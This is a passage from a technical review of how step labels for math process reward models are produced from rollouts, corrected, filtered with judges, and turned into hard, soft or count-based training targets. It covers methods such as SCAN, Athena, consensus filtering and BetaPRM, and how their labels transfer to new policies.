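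A distance of 2 helps only if the first bad label comes at most two steps late. This happens about 53% of the time in the earlier example, where the completer recovers from a wrong step 40% of the time and that rate halves at each further step.

SCAN also saves computation. The same model writes and completes the solutions, so its self-confidence can be estimated from the 64 or 128 solutions it writes for each problem. SCAN runs rollouts only for solutions with wrong answers, and stops at the first step from which all eight rollouts fail. The training set also includes solutions with correct answers to high-confidence problems, with every step labelled good. Ding and colleagues concede that this leaves mistakes undetected in solutions that reach the right answer.

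### What SCAN achieved

SCAN trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM on 101,000 solutions to MATH problems, all written and completed by a 1.5-billion-parameter model. This PRM scored 56.8 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 for the PRM trained on PRM800K's human labels. Adding about 97,000 solutions from two more completers, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, raised SCAN's score to 59.1.

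The paper reports a gain of 39.2 points, from 19.9 to 59.1. However, 19.9 is the score of the PRM's base model when prompted to find the errors itself, so the gain includes the full effect of training it as a PRM. A better comparison is the 40.1 that Zhang and colleagues got by training the same base model on 860,000 solutions with uncorrected rollout labels. SCAN scored much higher with far less data, though the problems and completers also differed.

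On hard problems, SCAN makes PRMs much better at locating errors but only slightly better at accepting correct solutions. On OlympiadBench, the PRM trained on uncorrected labels located 12.7% of the errors and accepted 41.3% of the correct solutions, while the better SCAN model located 44.2% and accepted 47.8%. That model still rejects more than half of the correct solutions, whereas the PRM trained on human labels accepts 87.3%. Remaining under-estimation could explain this, as could SCAN's restriction to problems that its completers find fairly easy.

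Ding and colleagues started from uncorrected labels on the larger data set and added the corrections one at a time to test each part of the method. Softer labels near the detected error and division by self-confidence each improved both ProcessBench and best-of-N results. Without any correction, the PRM soon overfitted the noise. A tolerance distance of 2 worked better than 0, which gives hard labels throughout, and better than a distance long enough to cover the whole solution. The gain from mixing completers is harder to interpret because the mixed data set was also nearly twice as large. Most of that gain was on GSM8K and MATH, and the score on Omni-MATH fell from 46.5 to 44.2.

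The team also found that the corrections reduced label noise on ProcessBench from 56.2% to 19.1% for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, and from 51.8% to 29.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, so Llama, the weaker completer, ended with the cleaner labels. This fits the earlier finding that Qwen's late errors cluster on high-confidence problems, the ones SCAN keeps.

### Keeping only the labels on which two completers agree

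*Athena*, from June 2025, discards doubtful labels instead of correcting them. Wang and colleagues label each step with a weak completer and a strong one, then keep only the steps that get the same hard label from both. The weak completer's good labels are fairly trustworthy because it seldom recovers from a mistake, and the strong completer's bad labels are fairly trustworthy because it seldom fails after a correct step. If the strong completer succeeds wherever the weak one does, the steps kept are exactly those that the weak completer labels good or the strong one labels bad.

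In the team's check on 50 PRM800K problems, the weak completer's labels were 78.2% accurate and the strong one's were 83.4% accurate, but accuracy rose to 94.1% on the steps where they agreed. The team also tried other pairs. The last two columns of the table below use the same calculation as the earlier estimate that the original pair disagreed on about 30% of steps, and assume that every completer labelled the same steps.

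| Pair of completers | Accuracy where they agree (%) | Steps on which they agree (%) | Steps that both get wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B | 82.3 | 90 | 16 |
| Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3-70B | 85.6 | 96 | 14 |
| Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-72B | 94.1 | 70 | 4 |
| Qwen2-7B and Qwen2.5-72B | 95.2 | 70 | 3 |

The two large models almost always agree, but they also make the same mistakes. Both are wrong on 14% of steps, compared with about 2.5% if their errors were independent. A second large model is therefore nearly useless as a check on the first. Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-72B are both wrong on about 4% of steps, close to the 3.6% expected if their errors were independent. Fifty problems is a small sample, but the difference between the two kinds of pair is large. Using more than two completers brought no significant improvement.

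However, the filter discards particular kinds of step. In the two-completer example with eight rollouts, the strong completer labels the wrong step good 98% of the time and the weak one always labels it bad. Athena would almost always discard that step, so it would almost never mislabel it. It would also discard the right step 43% of the time. A PRM trained on the remaining steps gets few examples of mistakes that a strong model can repair or correct steps that a weak model can't finish from, which are the cases where it most needs guidance.

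The trained PRM improved less than the jump in label accuracy suggests. The team used Qwen2.5-VL models with 3 and 72 billion parameters, which handle images and text, to label solutions to visual and text-only problems. In best-of-8 tests on MathVista, a benchmark of visual mathematics, a PRM trained on 5,000 filtered solutions reached 74.1%, and one trained on 5,000 random solutions reached 73.1%. On WeMath, another benchmark, the scores were 45.8% and 45.2%.

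Filtering looks better as a way to save computation. After two other improvements to training, the 5,000 filtered solutions gave 75.2% on MathVista, almost the same as the 75.5% from 300,000 unfiltered ones, and labelling the filtered set took about a forty-fifth of the GPU time. But 5,000 random solutions scored not much lower, so much of the saving may come from using less data. On VisualProcessBench, which tests judgements of individual steps, the finished PRM scored 65.9 against 62.0 for an earlier PRM, but the two differ in too many ways to attribute the gain to the filter.

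Athena keeps a label only when both completers agree on it, so the choice of completers affects which steps the PRM is trained on as well as how accurate their labels are. A badly chosen pair would keep many more wrong labels, as the table shows.

### Discarding rollouts that revise the step

A successful rollout is poor evidence that a step is right if it succeeded by correcting that step. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie and colleagues have a judge model check every successful rollout for such corrections. If the judge finds that a rollout revised the step being labelled, they count that rollout as a failure for the step, then calculate the hard label as usual.

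The judge has to be very reliable, because a single missed correction is enough to give a wrong step a good hard label. Suppose the strong completer in the example succeeds after the wrong step only by correcting it, and the judge catches 90% of these corrections. Filtering then lowers the success rate from 0.4 to 0.04, but the chance of at least one success in eight rollouts only falls from 98% to 28%. A rollout that avoids the mistake without mentioning it would be even harder to catch.

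The filter most improved the labels from the general 7-billion-parameter completer. With a judge of the same size, their F1 rose from 0.521 to 0.685 and their accuracy from 61.0% to 68.2%. If F1 is read as before, wrong steps labelled bad rose from 21% to 35% of all steps, while correct steps labelled good fell from 40% to 34%. So about two thirds of the filter's changes corrected a label. Xie and colleagues call the filter high-precision, but on these figures the judge also labelled a fair number of correct steps as bad.

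Labels from different completers became more alike after filtering with the 7B judge. F1 across the seven completers ranged from 0.521 to 0.698 before filtering and from 0.680 to 0.731 after. This is the clearest evidence that any of these methods reduces dependence on the completer. Accuracy still didn't exceed 69.3%, so some of the convergence may come from mistakes that the judge makes on every completer's rollouts.

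Besides detecting revisions, the judge is prompted to assess whether the step is correct, given the problem, the earlier steps and the rollout. Its own assessment of the mathematics can therefore decide the label. Replacing the 7B judge with a 14B one lowered the F1 for the general 32B completer from 0.680 to 0.634 and raised the F1 for the general 7B completer from 0.685 to 0.709. Because the judge receives only successful rollouts, it can't fix the label of a correct step from which every rollout failed.

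### Letting the PRM revise its own labels

To deal with those remaining failures, Xie and colleagues train a PRM on the filtered labels and let it correct them. If $r$ is the PRM's score for a step, $y$ the current label and $\delta$ a threshold, the new label is

$$y_{\text{new}} = \begin{cases} r & \text{if } |r - y| > \delta \\ y & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

They then train again on the new labels, and repeat the process with thresholds of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. This can work because a PRM learns from many similar steps at once. If a completer happened to fail after one correct step but succeeded after most steps like it, the PRM will probably give that step a high score, and the label will be corrected. This doesn't help when a completer fails after nearly all steps of some kind, because the PRM then learns the same bias.

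Xie and colleagues justify the rule by saying that little noise remains after filtering, so when a label and a prediction strongly disagree, the label is more likely to be wrong. That seems inconsistent with their own check on PRM800K, where about 31% of the labels from the completer and judge they used were still wrong after filtering. The method may still work if most of those errors are irregular enough for training to average them out.

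They trained PRMs at each stage on 128,000 solutions, with eight rollouts per step from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and the 7B judge. The last four columns show how many errors each PRM located and how many correct solutions it accepted on two of ProcessBench's four parts.

| Labels | ProcessBench F1 | MATH errors located (%) | MATH correct accepted (%) | OlympiadBench errors located (%) | OlympiadBench correct accepted (%) |
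|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts only | 30.4 | 21.5 | 77.8 | 12.6 | 60.1 |
| After the judge's filter | 44.3 | 41.9 | 78.5 | 22.5 | 61.2 |
| After relabelling as well | 57.4 | 55.2 | 79.8 | 35.8 | 60.5 |

(The accuracies published for the middle PRM imply an average F1 of about 47 rather than 44.3, which doesn't change the order.)

The overall gain is large, and nearly all of it comes from locating more errors. The share of correct solutions that the PRM accepts barely changed on OlympiadBench. Omni-MATH is the exception, with a rise from 55.7% to 61.9% at the relabelling stage. One would expect a clear rise on both if relabelling had mainly fixed correct steps that were labelled as errors. But fixing those labels could also improve error location, by stopping the PRM from flagging a correct step before the first real error, so the results don't rule out the authors' explanation.

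The size of the PRM matters too. When Xie and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter PRM in the same way, its F1 rose only from 26.0 to 39.0, and it accepted a smaller share of correct solutions on three of the four parts than it had with plain rollout labels. On GSM8K that share fell from 89.3% to 77.3%. When a PRM corrects its own training labels, the labels depend on its ability as well as on that of the completer and the judge.

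### Requiring a judge and the rollouts to agree

Zhang and colleagues check rollout labels against a judge model. In their method, consensus filtering, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct reads each solution and finds the first wrong step without seeing any rollouts. They keep the solution only if the rollout labels place the first error at the same step.

As with Athena's pairs, this works best if the two sources make different mistakes. Zhang and colleagues trained a PRM on each source, and the results suggest that they do. On GSM8K, the PRM trained on rollouts located 62.3% of errors, while the one trained on the judge's labels located only 44.0%. On OlympiadBench, the PRM trained on the judge's labels did better, locating 24.7% compared with 12.7%. The judge seems to miss mistakes in easy solutions, whereas the rollout labels are weakest on hard ones.

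Filtering kept 350,000 of the 860,000 solutions, about 40%. The PRM's F1 on ProcessBench was 40.1 when it was trained on all the rollout labels and 46.3 when it was trained on the filtered ones. But training on the judge's labels alone, for all 860,000 solutions, gave 46.5. At this scale, adding rollouts to the judge's labels did not improve the score, so a team that already had those labels could have skipped the eight rollouts per step.

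Zhang and colleagues emphasise that the filtered set matched the judge with 40% of the data. To show that filtering for agreement selects more useful solutions, they would also need to train a PRM on 350,000 randomly chosen solutions with the judge's labels. If that PRM also scored about 46, the filter would only have shrunk the data set.

The PRM that the team eventually released is better evidence that the rollouts help. The team trained it on a larger data set filtered in the same way. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, while the 72-billion-parameter judge scored 61.2 when asked to find the errors directly. A model trained only to imitate the judge might not have beaten it by so much. Requiring the judge's labels to agree with the rollouts may have removed many of the judge's mistakes, but nobody has published a PRM trained at that scale on the judge's labels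 alone.

Combining rollout labels with a judge's labels also works better when the rollout labels are cleaner. Ding and colleagues combined the two on 100,000 solutions, using QwQ-32B as the judge. The resulting PRM scored 52.5 with ordinary rollout labels and 60.8 with SCAN's. SCAN's labels without a judge gave 56.8, so correcting the completer's bias gave a higher score here than adding a judge to uncorrected labels.

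### Depending on a judge instead

In both methods that use a judge, the labels depend on the choice of judge, and judges differ a great deal. Zhang and colleagues report ProcessBench scores of 45.5 for Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, 61.2 for the general Qwen model of the same size and 87.9 for OpenAI's o1-mini, all released in 2024.

Relying on a judge is still better for someone who wants labels of correctness. If two judges disagree about whether a step is correct, at least one is wrong, and a more accurate judge will give better labels. A stronger completer will not necessarily give better labels. But as judges improve, there is less reason to run rollouts that only confirm their findings.

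When the label is meant as a forecast, a judge can make a good label worse. The strong completer in the example reaches the right answer 40% of the time after the wrong step. A perfect judge that discarded every rollout that corrected the step would lower the label from 0.4 to 0. A search program using that label would then abandon a partial solution that the strong model could still have finished correctly.

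## Hard labels, soft labels and success counts

After running eight rollouts from a step, a team knows how many reached the correct answer. It can turn that number into a yes or no (a hard label), train on the fraction (a soft label), or keep the count. People who want correctness labels have reason to prefer a yes or no, and people who want step values have reason to keep the number. Experiments have produced results in favour of each, but they also differed in training loss, data and test.

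### A test of the step or a measurement of its value

Rollouts can be used to test whether a step is correct. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) give the usual argument for hard labels in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, the paper that introduced OmegaPRM. Leaving false positives aside, they consider a prefix correct if any rollout from it succeeds, so successes after the first add no information about whether it is correct.

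But a completer that can repair mistakes produces many false positives. As before, let $\rho$ be the share of steps that are correct, $p_+$ the completer's success rate after a correct step and $p_-$ its success rate after a wrong one. After $k$ successes in $N$ rollouts, the odds that the step is correct are

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\left(\frac{p_+}{p_-}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{1-p_+}{1-p_-}\right)^{N-k}$$

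If the completer never recovers from a wrong step, $p_-$ is 0 and a single success proves that the step is correct. Otherwise each success only raises the odds that the step is correct and each failure lowers them, so the count matters even when the goal is only to judge correctness.

Soft labels are the obvious choice for estimating step values. Hard labels are little help to a search program choosing between a prefix with a value of 0.9 and one with a value of 0.2, because both will usually be labeled good.

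In theory, though, a PRM can learn the same ranking of steps from either kind of label. A PRM that learned perfectly from soft labels would score each step $V$, and one that learned perfectly from hard labels would score it $1-(1-V)^N$. The second score rises whenever the first does. With $N = 8$, a cut-off of 0.5 on the hard-label scores would flag the same steps as a cut-off of 0.083 on the soft-label scores.

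Real PRMs learn imperfectly, and the labels affect which mistakes they make. The hard-label score rises from 0 to 0.83 as $V$ rises from 0 to 0.2, but only from 0.996 to almost 1 as $V$ rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Hard labels therefore train a PRM mainly to recognize whether the completer ever succeeds from a step. Soft labels also train it to distinguish between promising steps.

### Three conflicting results

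The Math-Shepherd team found no substantial difference between PRMs trained on hard and soft labels, and suggested that the hard labels were already good enough. Another possible explanation is that the two kinds of label were nearly the same. They are identical when the soft label is exactly 0 or 1, and Sun and colleagues found that soft labels clustered near those values in a similar data set, which used LLemma-7B as the completer and eight rollouts per step.

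Luo and colleagues found that soft labels worked clearly better than hard labels. They trained PRMs on OmegaPRM data and tested how accurately each one classified single steps in solutions to MATH test problems. Soft labels gave 70.1% and hard labels 63.3%. OmegaPRM stores its rollouts in a tree, where the same prefix often has several next steps, so the team could also train a PRM on preferences between those steps. This pairwise method scored 64.2%.

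The OmegaPRM data probably suited soft labels. The team left out problems that were too easy or too hard for the model, and OmegaPRM chooses which rollouts to search from prefixes where some attempts succeed and others fail. Fractions well between 0 and 1 should therefore be common, and these labels lose the most information when a team rounds them up to 1. The test set is also small, according to the paper, so the result is less certain than it looks. If the two accuracies were independent, the gap of 6.8 points would be about one and a half standard errors with 200 test steps and over three with 1,000.

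Zhang and colleagues found that hard and soft labels tied on 3 million training samples, but hard labels did much better after consensus filtering reduced the set to 1.5 million. This filtering keeps a solution only if a judge model and the rollouts place the first error at the same step. Both teams used cross-entropy for hard labels but different losses for soft ones.

| Experiment | Loss for soft labels | Measure | Hard labels | Soft labels |
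|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Cross-entropy | Accuracy on single steps (%) | 63.3 | 70.1 |
| Zhang and colleagues, before filtering | Squared error | ProcessBench F1 | 40.2 | 40.2 |
| Zhang and colleagues, after filtering | Squared error | ProcessBench F1 | 66.5 | 49.3 |

Before filtering, the two PRMs' F1 scores were within 0.6 points of each other on each of ProcessBench's four parts. Zhang and colleagues think noise in the labels hid the difference. But we would also expect similar scores if both PRMs had learned to rank steps in roughly the same order and each had a suitable cut-off.

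### Why filtering favoured hard labels

After filtering, the hard labels are identical to the judge's labels. If the judge and the rollouts agree on the first error, they also agree that every earlier step is correct, and Zhang and colleagues delete the later steps. The soft labels still show how often the completer succeeded. If two of eight rollouts from a correct step succeed, the step gets a hard label of 1, the same as the judge's label, and a soft label of 0.25.

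After filtering, the hard labels were judge-confirmed labels of correctness, while the soft labels estimated a completer's success. The team compared them on a benchmark that measures correctness. The 17-point gap is good evidence for hard labels in a pipeline that filters this way and aims to find errors, but much weaker evidence about hard and soft labels in general.

Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that soft labels below 1 on fully correct steps make it harder for a PRM to tell correct steps from wrong ones. They also object that eight rollouts give only a crude fraction, but that was equally true before filtering, when the two PRMs tied.

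The loss may have added to the gap. If a PRM's score is 0.115 below the label, squared error penalises it equally whether the label is 0.125 or 0.5, while cross-entropy penalises it more than seven times as much at 0.125 as at 0.5. In the filtered data, every correct step has a soft label of at least 0.125 and every wrong step has a label of 0. Squared error therefore does little to make the PRM accurate between 0 and 0.125, the range that separates them. Training on the filtered soft labels with cross-entropy would be a fairer test. The loss can't be the whole explanation, because the team used the same losses before filtering.

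One result suggests that the choice of benchmark doesn't fully explain the advantage of hard labels. In best-of-8 on the unfiltered data, the PRM trained on hard labels scored 65.5% and the one trained on soft labels 64.4% when the team multiplied the step scores. (A chart in the same paper gives 65.4% for both.) When the team used only the last step's score, which suits forecasts better, hard labels still led by 66.9% to 65.5%. The difference in loss could also explain this lead.

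### The best threshold depends on the completer

Hard labeling can require more than one success before it marks a step as good. Zhang and colleagues trained PRMs on the 3 million unfiltered samples with eight thresholds. The last column of this table is calculated from the binomial distribution.

| Successes needed in 8 rollouts | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 (%) | Chance of a good label when the step value is 0.5 |
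|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.2 | 65.5 | 99.6% |
| 2 | 40.2 | 65.3 | 96% |
| 3 | 39.0 | 65.0 | 86% |
| 4 | 37.9 | 64.8 | 64% |
| 5 | 36.6 | 64.9 | 36% |
| 6 | 35.6 | 64.5 | 14% |
| 7 | 33.6 | 64.6 | 4% |
| 8 | 29.5 | 64.4 | 0.4% |

The team concluded that one success should be enough. Requiring two did not lower the F1, but stricter thresholds made it steadily worse, likely because of under-estimation. If all eight rollouts must succeed, even a correct step with a value of 0.9 gets a bad label 57% of the time. Stricter thresholds may also have left less training data, if the team still deleted every step after the first bad label.

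This result probably won't hold for a much stronger completer. The next table applies the odds formula to an equal mix of right and wrong steps, with eight rollouts per step. The first two completers come from the invented example near the start, and the third is a hypothetical model that repairs most mistakes.

| Completer | Success after a right step | Success after a wrong step | Best number of successes to require | Label accuracy with that number | Label accuracy if one success is enough |
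|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 78% | 78% |
| Strong | 0.9 | 0.4 | 6 | 96% | 51% |
| Very strong | 0.95 | 0.8 | 8 | 75% | 50% |

With the strong completer, the one-success rule is barely better than guessing, but requiring six successes gives the most accurate labels in the table. With the very strong completer, a quarter of the labels are wrong even at the best threshold, because the model succeeds almost as often after a wrong step as after a right one.

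Zhang and colleagues used Qwen mathematics models as completers. In the comparison of seven completers described earlier, such models passed fewer wrong steps than general models, so a low threshold suits them. A team using a long-reasoning model as its completer should retest the threshold.

The best threshold can also vary from problem to problem, because the same model can be weak on olympiad problems and very strong on grade-school ones. This is a reason to compare the success rate after a step with the success rate from the start of the solution, as SCAN and EpicPRM do.

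### What the fraction leaves out

A soft label keeps more information than a hard one, but it omits the number of rollouts. Getting 1 success in 2 rollouts and 8 in 16 both give 0.5, although 8 in 16 is much better evidence that the value is near 0.5. This matters most for methods such as AMCS, which runs between 6 and 32 rollouts depending on the step.

*From Static to Dynamic*, the paper that introduced AMCS, argues that soft labels preserve this uncertainty because labels near 0.5 contribute weaker gradients and so change the PRM less during training. The gradients are weaker only while the PRM's own score is also near 0.5. With cross-entropy, the gradient is proportional to $r - y$, the score minus the label. If the score is 0.9, a label of 0.5 gives a gradient of 0.4, four times as large as the gradient from a label of 1. The number of rollouts doesn't enter the formula, so a label of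 0.5 pulls the score towards 0.5 just as strongly after six rollouts as after 32.

### Predicting a distribution over values

Sun and colleagues (in their 2025 paper) addressed the uncertainty by having the PRM predict a distribution. With eight rollouts there are nine possible soft labels, from 0 to 1 in steps of one eighth. Their PRM gives each of the nine a probability $q_i$, and the average is its estimate of the step value:

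$$\hat{V}(s) = \sum_{i=0}^{8} q_i(s)\,\frac{i}{8}$$

They trained it either with squared error on this average or with cross-entropy, which fits the nine probabilities to a bell curve centred on the soft label $\hat{y}$, with variance $\hat{y}(1-\hat{y})/8$. For a soft label of 0.5, the curve puts roughly 28% of its weight on four successes, 22% each on three and five, and the rest further out. This trains the PRM to give substantial probability to three and five successes too, since a step with four could easily have had either.

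The team compared these methods with ordinary squared-error training on a single score. It used the PRMs to pick solutions to a 500-problem MATH sample and to guide a beam search with eight beams. All figures are percentages of problems solved.

| Training method | Qwen, best-of-128 | Qwen, beam search | DeepSeek, best-of-128 | DeepSeek, beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single score, final step only | 31.2 | 45.8 | 13.2 | 14.0 |
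| Single score, every step | 30.6 | 56.0 | 24.4 | 46.2 |
| Distribution, squared error | 31.8 | 56.4 | 25.8 | 46.0 |
| Distribution, bell curve | 31.8 | 56.0 | 26.4 | 47.0 |

Predicting a distribution for every step instead of a single score raised best-of-128 accuracy by 1.2 to 2 points, or six to ten problems. In beam search, the effect ranged from a loss of 0.2 points to a gain of 0.8. Labelling every step instead of only the last one made a far bigger difference to beam search, about 10 points with the Qwen base model and 32 with the DeepSeek one. This supports using soft labels when a search relies on forecasts, but the team did not train a PRM on hard labels for comparison.

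The bell curve has zero variance when the soft label is 0 or 1, as most of the labels are. If all eight completions fail, the PRM trains on a target of exactly 0, with no uncertainty, even though the step value may be higher.

### A likelihood for the count

The natural way to avoid this problem is to train on the probability of the observed count. If a PRM's score is $r$, the number of successes $K$ in $N$ rollouts follows a binomial distribution, and the negative log of its probability is

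$$-\log \Pr(K \mid N, r) = N\left[-\hat{y}\log r - (1-\hat{y})\log(1-r)\right] + \text{constant}, \qquad \hat{y} = \frac{K}{N}$$

The expression in brackets is the cross-entropy for a soft label, so the simplest count-based loss is soft-label training with each step's loss multiplied by its number of rollouts.

In *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, from May 2026, Li and colleagues go further and have the PRM predict how reliable its own score is. Their model, BetaPRM, has two outputs for each step. One is the expected step value $\mu$. The other is a concentration $\kappa$, which is high when the PRM is confident that the true value is close to $\mu$. Together they define a beta distribution over the value, with parameters $\alpha = \mu\kappa$ and $\beta = (1-\mu)\kappa$. Averaging the binomial probability over that distribution gives the loss for one step:

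$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{count}} = -\log\left[\binom{N}{K}\frac{B(K+\alpha,\ N-K+\beta)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}\right]$$

where $B$ is the beta function. The team adds a penalty of $0.05\,\left|\mu - K/N\right|\kappa$, which discourages high confidence when the prediction and the observed fraction disagree. Training uses this penalty to adjust $\kappa$ but not $\mu$, so it doesn't pull the score towards a noisy fraction.

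Comparing two predictions, both with $\kappa = 20$, shows how the number of rollouts affects the loss. The table gives the probability of each result under each prediction.

| Prediction | 1 success in 2 | 8 successes in 16 |
|---|---|---|
| $\mu = 0.5$ | 0.476 | 0.146 |
| $\mu = 0.9$ | 0.171 | 0.0024 |
| Ratio | 2.8 | 61 |

If one of two completions succeeds, the evidence favours a success probability of 0.5 over 0.9 by less than three to one. If eight of 16 succeed, it favours 0.5 by about 3,500 to one. Ordinary soft-label training penalises a score of 0.9 equally in both cases, because the label is 0.5 in each.

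However, the experiments didn't test this advantage, because Li and colleagues trained on VisualPRM400K-v1.1, the visual reasoning data described earlier, which has 16 rollouts for every step. When $N$ is fixed, the simple binomial loss is soft-label cross-entropy multiplied by a constant, so any improvement must come from $\kappa$ or from how the team used it. Because the formula already accounts for sampling error, $\kappa$ mainly reflects how much the true values vary among steps that look alike to the PRM.

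The team compared BetaPRM with PRMs trained on soft labels using cross-entropy. The best-of-16 gains in this table are in percentage points over generating a single solution, averaged over four benchmarks. The error-detection scores are F1s on VisualProcessBench.

| Base model | Best-of-16 gain, soft labels | Best-of-16 gain, BetaPRM | Error detection, soft labels | Error detection, BetaPRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
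| InternVL3-14B | 7.75 | 9.04 | 61.90 | 61.90 |
| InternVL3-8B | 7.00 | 8.46 | 60.69 | 61.85 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 4.58 | 7.95 | 61.54 | 60.97 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6.45 | 9.11 | 62.23 | 62.91 |

BetaPRM was 1.3 to 3.4 points better at picking solutions with all four base models, but hardly better at finding errors. This fits the distinction between value and correctness.

The best-of-16 comparison also gave BetaPRM an advantage. For the soft-label PRMs, the team ranked solutions by their average step score. For BetaPRM, it also subtracted a penalty for uncertain steps, choosing the penalty's size and the cut-off for "uncertain" from a grid of 15 combinations. The paper doesn't report how well BetaPRM's average score does without the penalty, so the new loss may account for only part of the gain. Some of the benchmarks are also small. The largest improvement on OlympiadBench, from 11.33% to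 15.33%, appears to be six problems out of 150.

A second experiment gives better evidence that the learned uncertainty is useful. Here the PRM also decided when to stop generating candidates and which partial solutions to continue. The team gave the soft-label PRM a substitute measure of uncertainty, $\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$, and ranked solutions with the same formula for both PRMs. BetaPRM was still about 2 points more accurate on average with each of the two base models.

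Training this way requires data that includes the counts. Li and colleagues know of only one public PRM data set that reports them, so they tested the method only on visual reasoning. If a team publishes $K$ and $N$ for each step, others can compute soft labels or hard labels at any threshold, but they cannot recover the counts from hard labels alone.

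## Whether the labels serve a new policy

Teams usually label data and train a PRM once, and other people then use it with their own policies. Those policies often differ from the completer and may not have existed when the team made the labels. Whether the PRM still helps depends on how its errors change with the policy.

### Fitting error and policy gap

Let $R(s)$ be a PRM's score for a prefix, $\mu$ the completer behind its training labels and $\pi$ the policy that now uses it. The score's error as a forecast of the policy's success has the two parts described earlier:

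$$R(s) - V^{\pi}(s) = \underbrace{\left[R(s) - V^{\mu}(s)\right]}_{\text{fitting error}} + \underbrace{\left[V^{\mu}(s) - V^{\pi}(s)\right]}_{\text{policy gap}}$$

Fitting error tends to grow when the policy writes steps unlike those in the training data, for instance because it splits its work differently or makes mistakes absent from the training solutions. The policy gap remains even if the PRM fits its labels perfectly.

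| Remedy | Fitting error | Policy gap |
|---|---|---|
| More rollouts per step (soft labels) | Smaller | Unchanged |
| A larger PRM, or more solutions of the same kind | Usually smaller | Unchanged |
| New solutions from the policy, same completer | Smaller on the policy's steps | Unchanged |
| Old solutions, with the policy as completer | Still large on unfamiliar steps | Zero |
| New solutions from the policy, which also completes them | Smaller on the policy's steps | Zero |

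The PRM's fitting error and the gap between the completer and the policy can partly cancel, so correcting only one may increase the total error. Suppose the completer succeeds 70% of the time from a prefix, the policy succeeds 40% of the time, and the PRM scores the prefix 0.5. The fitting error is 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2 and the policy gap is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, so the score is 0.1 too high for the policy. Training the PRM to score the prefix 0.7 would remove the fitting error but increase the total error to 0.3.

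Hard labels add an error that is easy to mistake for a policy gap. With eight rollouts, a PRM that learned hard labels perfectly would give a score of 0.57 to a step whose value is 0.1, even if the policy and the completer were the same model. The formula above counts this as fitting error, and changing the completer won't remove it.

A policy gap also matters less for choosing between prefixes than for predicting success. It changes the choice only if it differs enough between the prefixes to reverse their order, as in the invented example where a strong and a weak policy succeed more often from different prefixes.

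A finished solution has a value of 1 or 0 for every model, so there is no policy gap at the last step. Best-of-N is therefore a weak test of whether the completer suits the policy. If the PRM's last score decides the choice, only fitting error can affect it. The gap affects the choice through the earlier steps when a team uses the minimum, product or average of the step scores.

### Best-of-N with another model's labels

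Most of the evidence on transfer nevertheless comes from best-of-N. The table compares majority vote with PRMs trained on rollout labels. Scores are percentages and are comparable only within a row, because each row uses different test problems.

| Completer | Policy | Candidates | Majority vote | PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLemma-7B | DeepSeek-67B, on GSM8K | 256 | 88.2 | 93.3 |
| LLemma-7B | DeepSeek-67B, on a MATH sample | 256 | 45.4 | 47.0 |
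| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with SCAN's corrections | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 8 | 68.7 | 69.1 |
| The same | Llama3.1-8B | 8 | 53.2 | 56.6 |
| Models from outside the Qwen family | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 8 | 66.2 | 64.2 to 64.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7B and 72B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 8 | 66.2 | 65.5 to 65.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-14B (general) | 8 | 75.8 | 71.5 |

The first two rows are the oldest, from 2023. Math-Shepherd trained a process reward model (PRM) on labels from a 7-billion-parameter completer, then used it to choose among solutions from a policy nearly ten times as large. On GSM8K, the policy's accuracy was 82.8% with a single solution and 93.3% when the PRM chose from 256.

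Little of that 10.5-point gain came from the step labels. Majority vote accounts for 5.4 points, and an outcome reward model, which needs no completer, reached 92.6% on GSM8K. The step labels improved on the outcome reward model by 0.7 points on GSM8K and 1.7 on the MATH sample. They also added 0.9 to 1.4 points on GSM8K for two other large policies, so the small completer's labels helped modestly.

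The completer and the policies had also learned from the same worked solutions, MetaMATH, so they probably wrote in similar ways. That similarity would have kept fitting error low, even though a 67-billion-parameter model must succeed from many prefixes where a 7-billion-parameter one fails. The result suggests that a policy gap caused mainly by a difference in strength does little harm to the ranking of finished solutions.

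Ding and colleagues tested one PRM, trained on corrected labels from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen completer, with two policies. It beat majority vote by 0.4 points with a Qwen policy and by 3.4 points with a Llama policy. If a mismatch between completer and policy were the main obstacle, we would expect the larger gain with the Qwen policy. The Llama policy did leave more room for improvement. At least one of its eight solutions was correct for 65.0% of problems, which was 11.8 points above majority vote, compared with a gap of 7.0 points for the Qwen policy. But the PRM also achieved a larger share of the possible gain with Llama, 29% compared with 6% for Qwen.

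A likely reason is that the team built the PRM from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which is also the Qwen policy and is much better at mathematics than the Llama policy. Such a PRM may catch many of a weaker model's mistakes but miss the ones its own base model tends to make. The same pattern appears when no completer is involved. A PRM trained from the same base model on the human labels in PRM800K beat majority vote by 0.6 points with the Qwen policy and by 3.1 points with the Llama policy.

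The 0.4-point gain is also smaller than the effect of choices unrelated to the completer. When Ding and colleagues ranked solutions by the last step's score instead of the lowest step score, the PRM trained on the larger of their two data sets fell from 70.1% to 68.9%.

Zhang and colleagues provide the main evidence against transfer. They tested four PRMs trained on rollouts from models outside the Qwen family, and all four did worse than taking the most common answer, which scored 66.2%. Math-Shepherd's own PRM scored 64.2%, two from an open project called RLHFlow scored 64.2% and 64.9%, and a Qwen model trained on Math-Shepherd's labels scored 64.3%.

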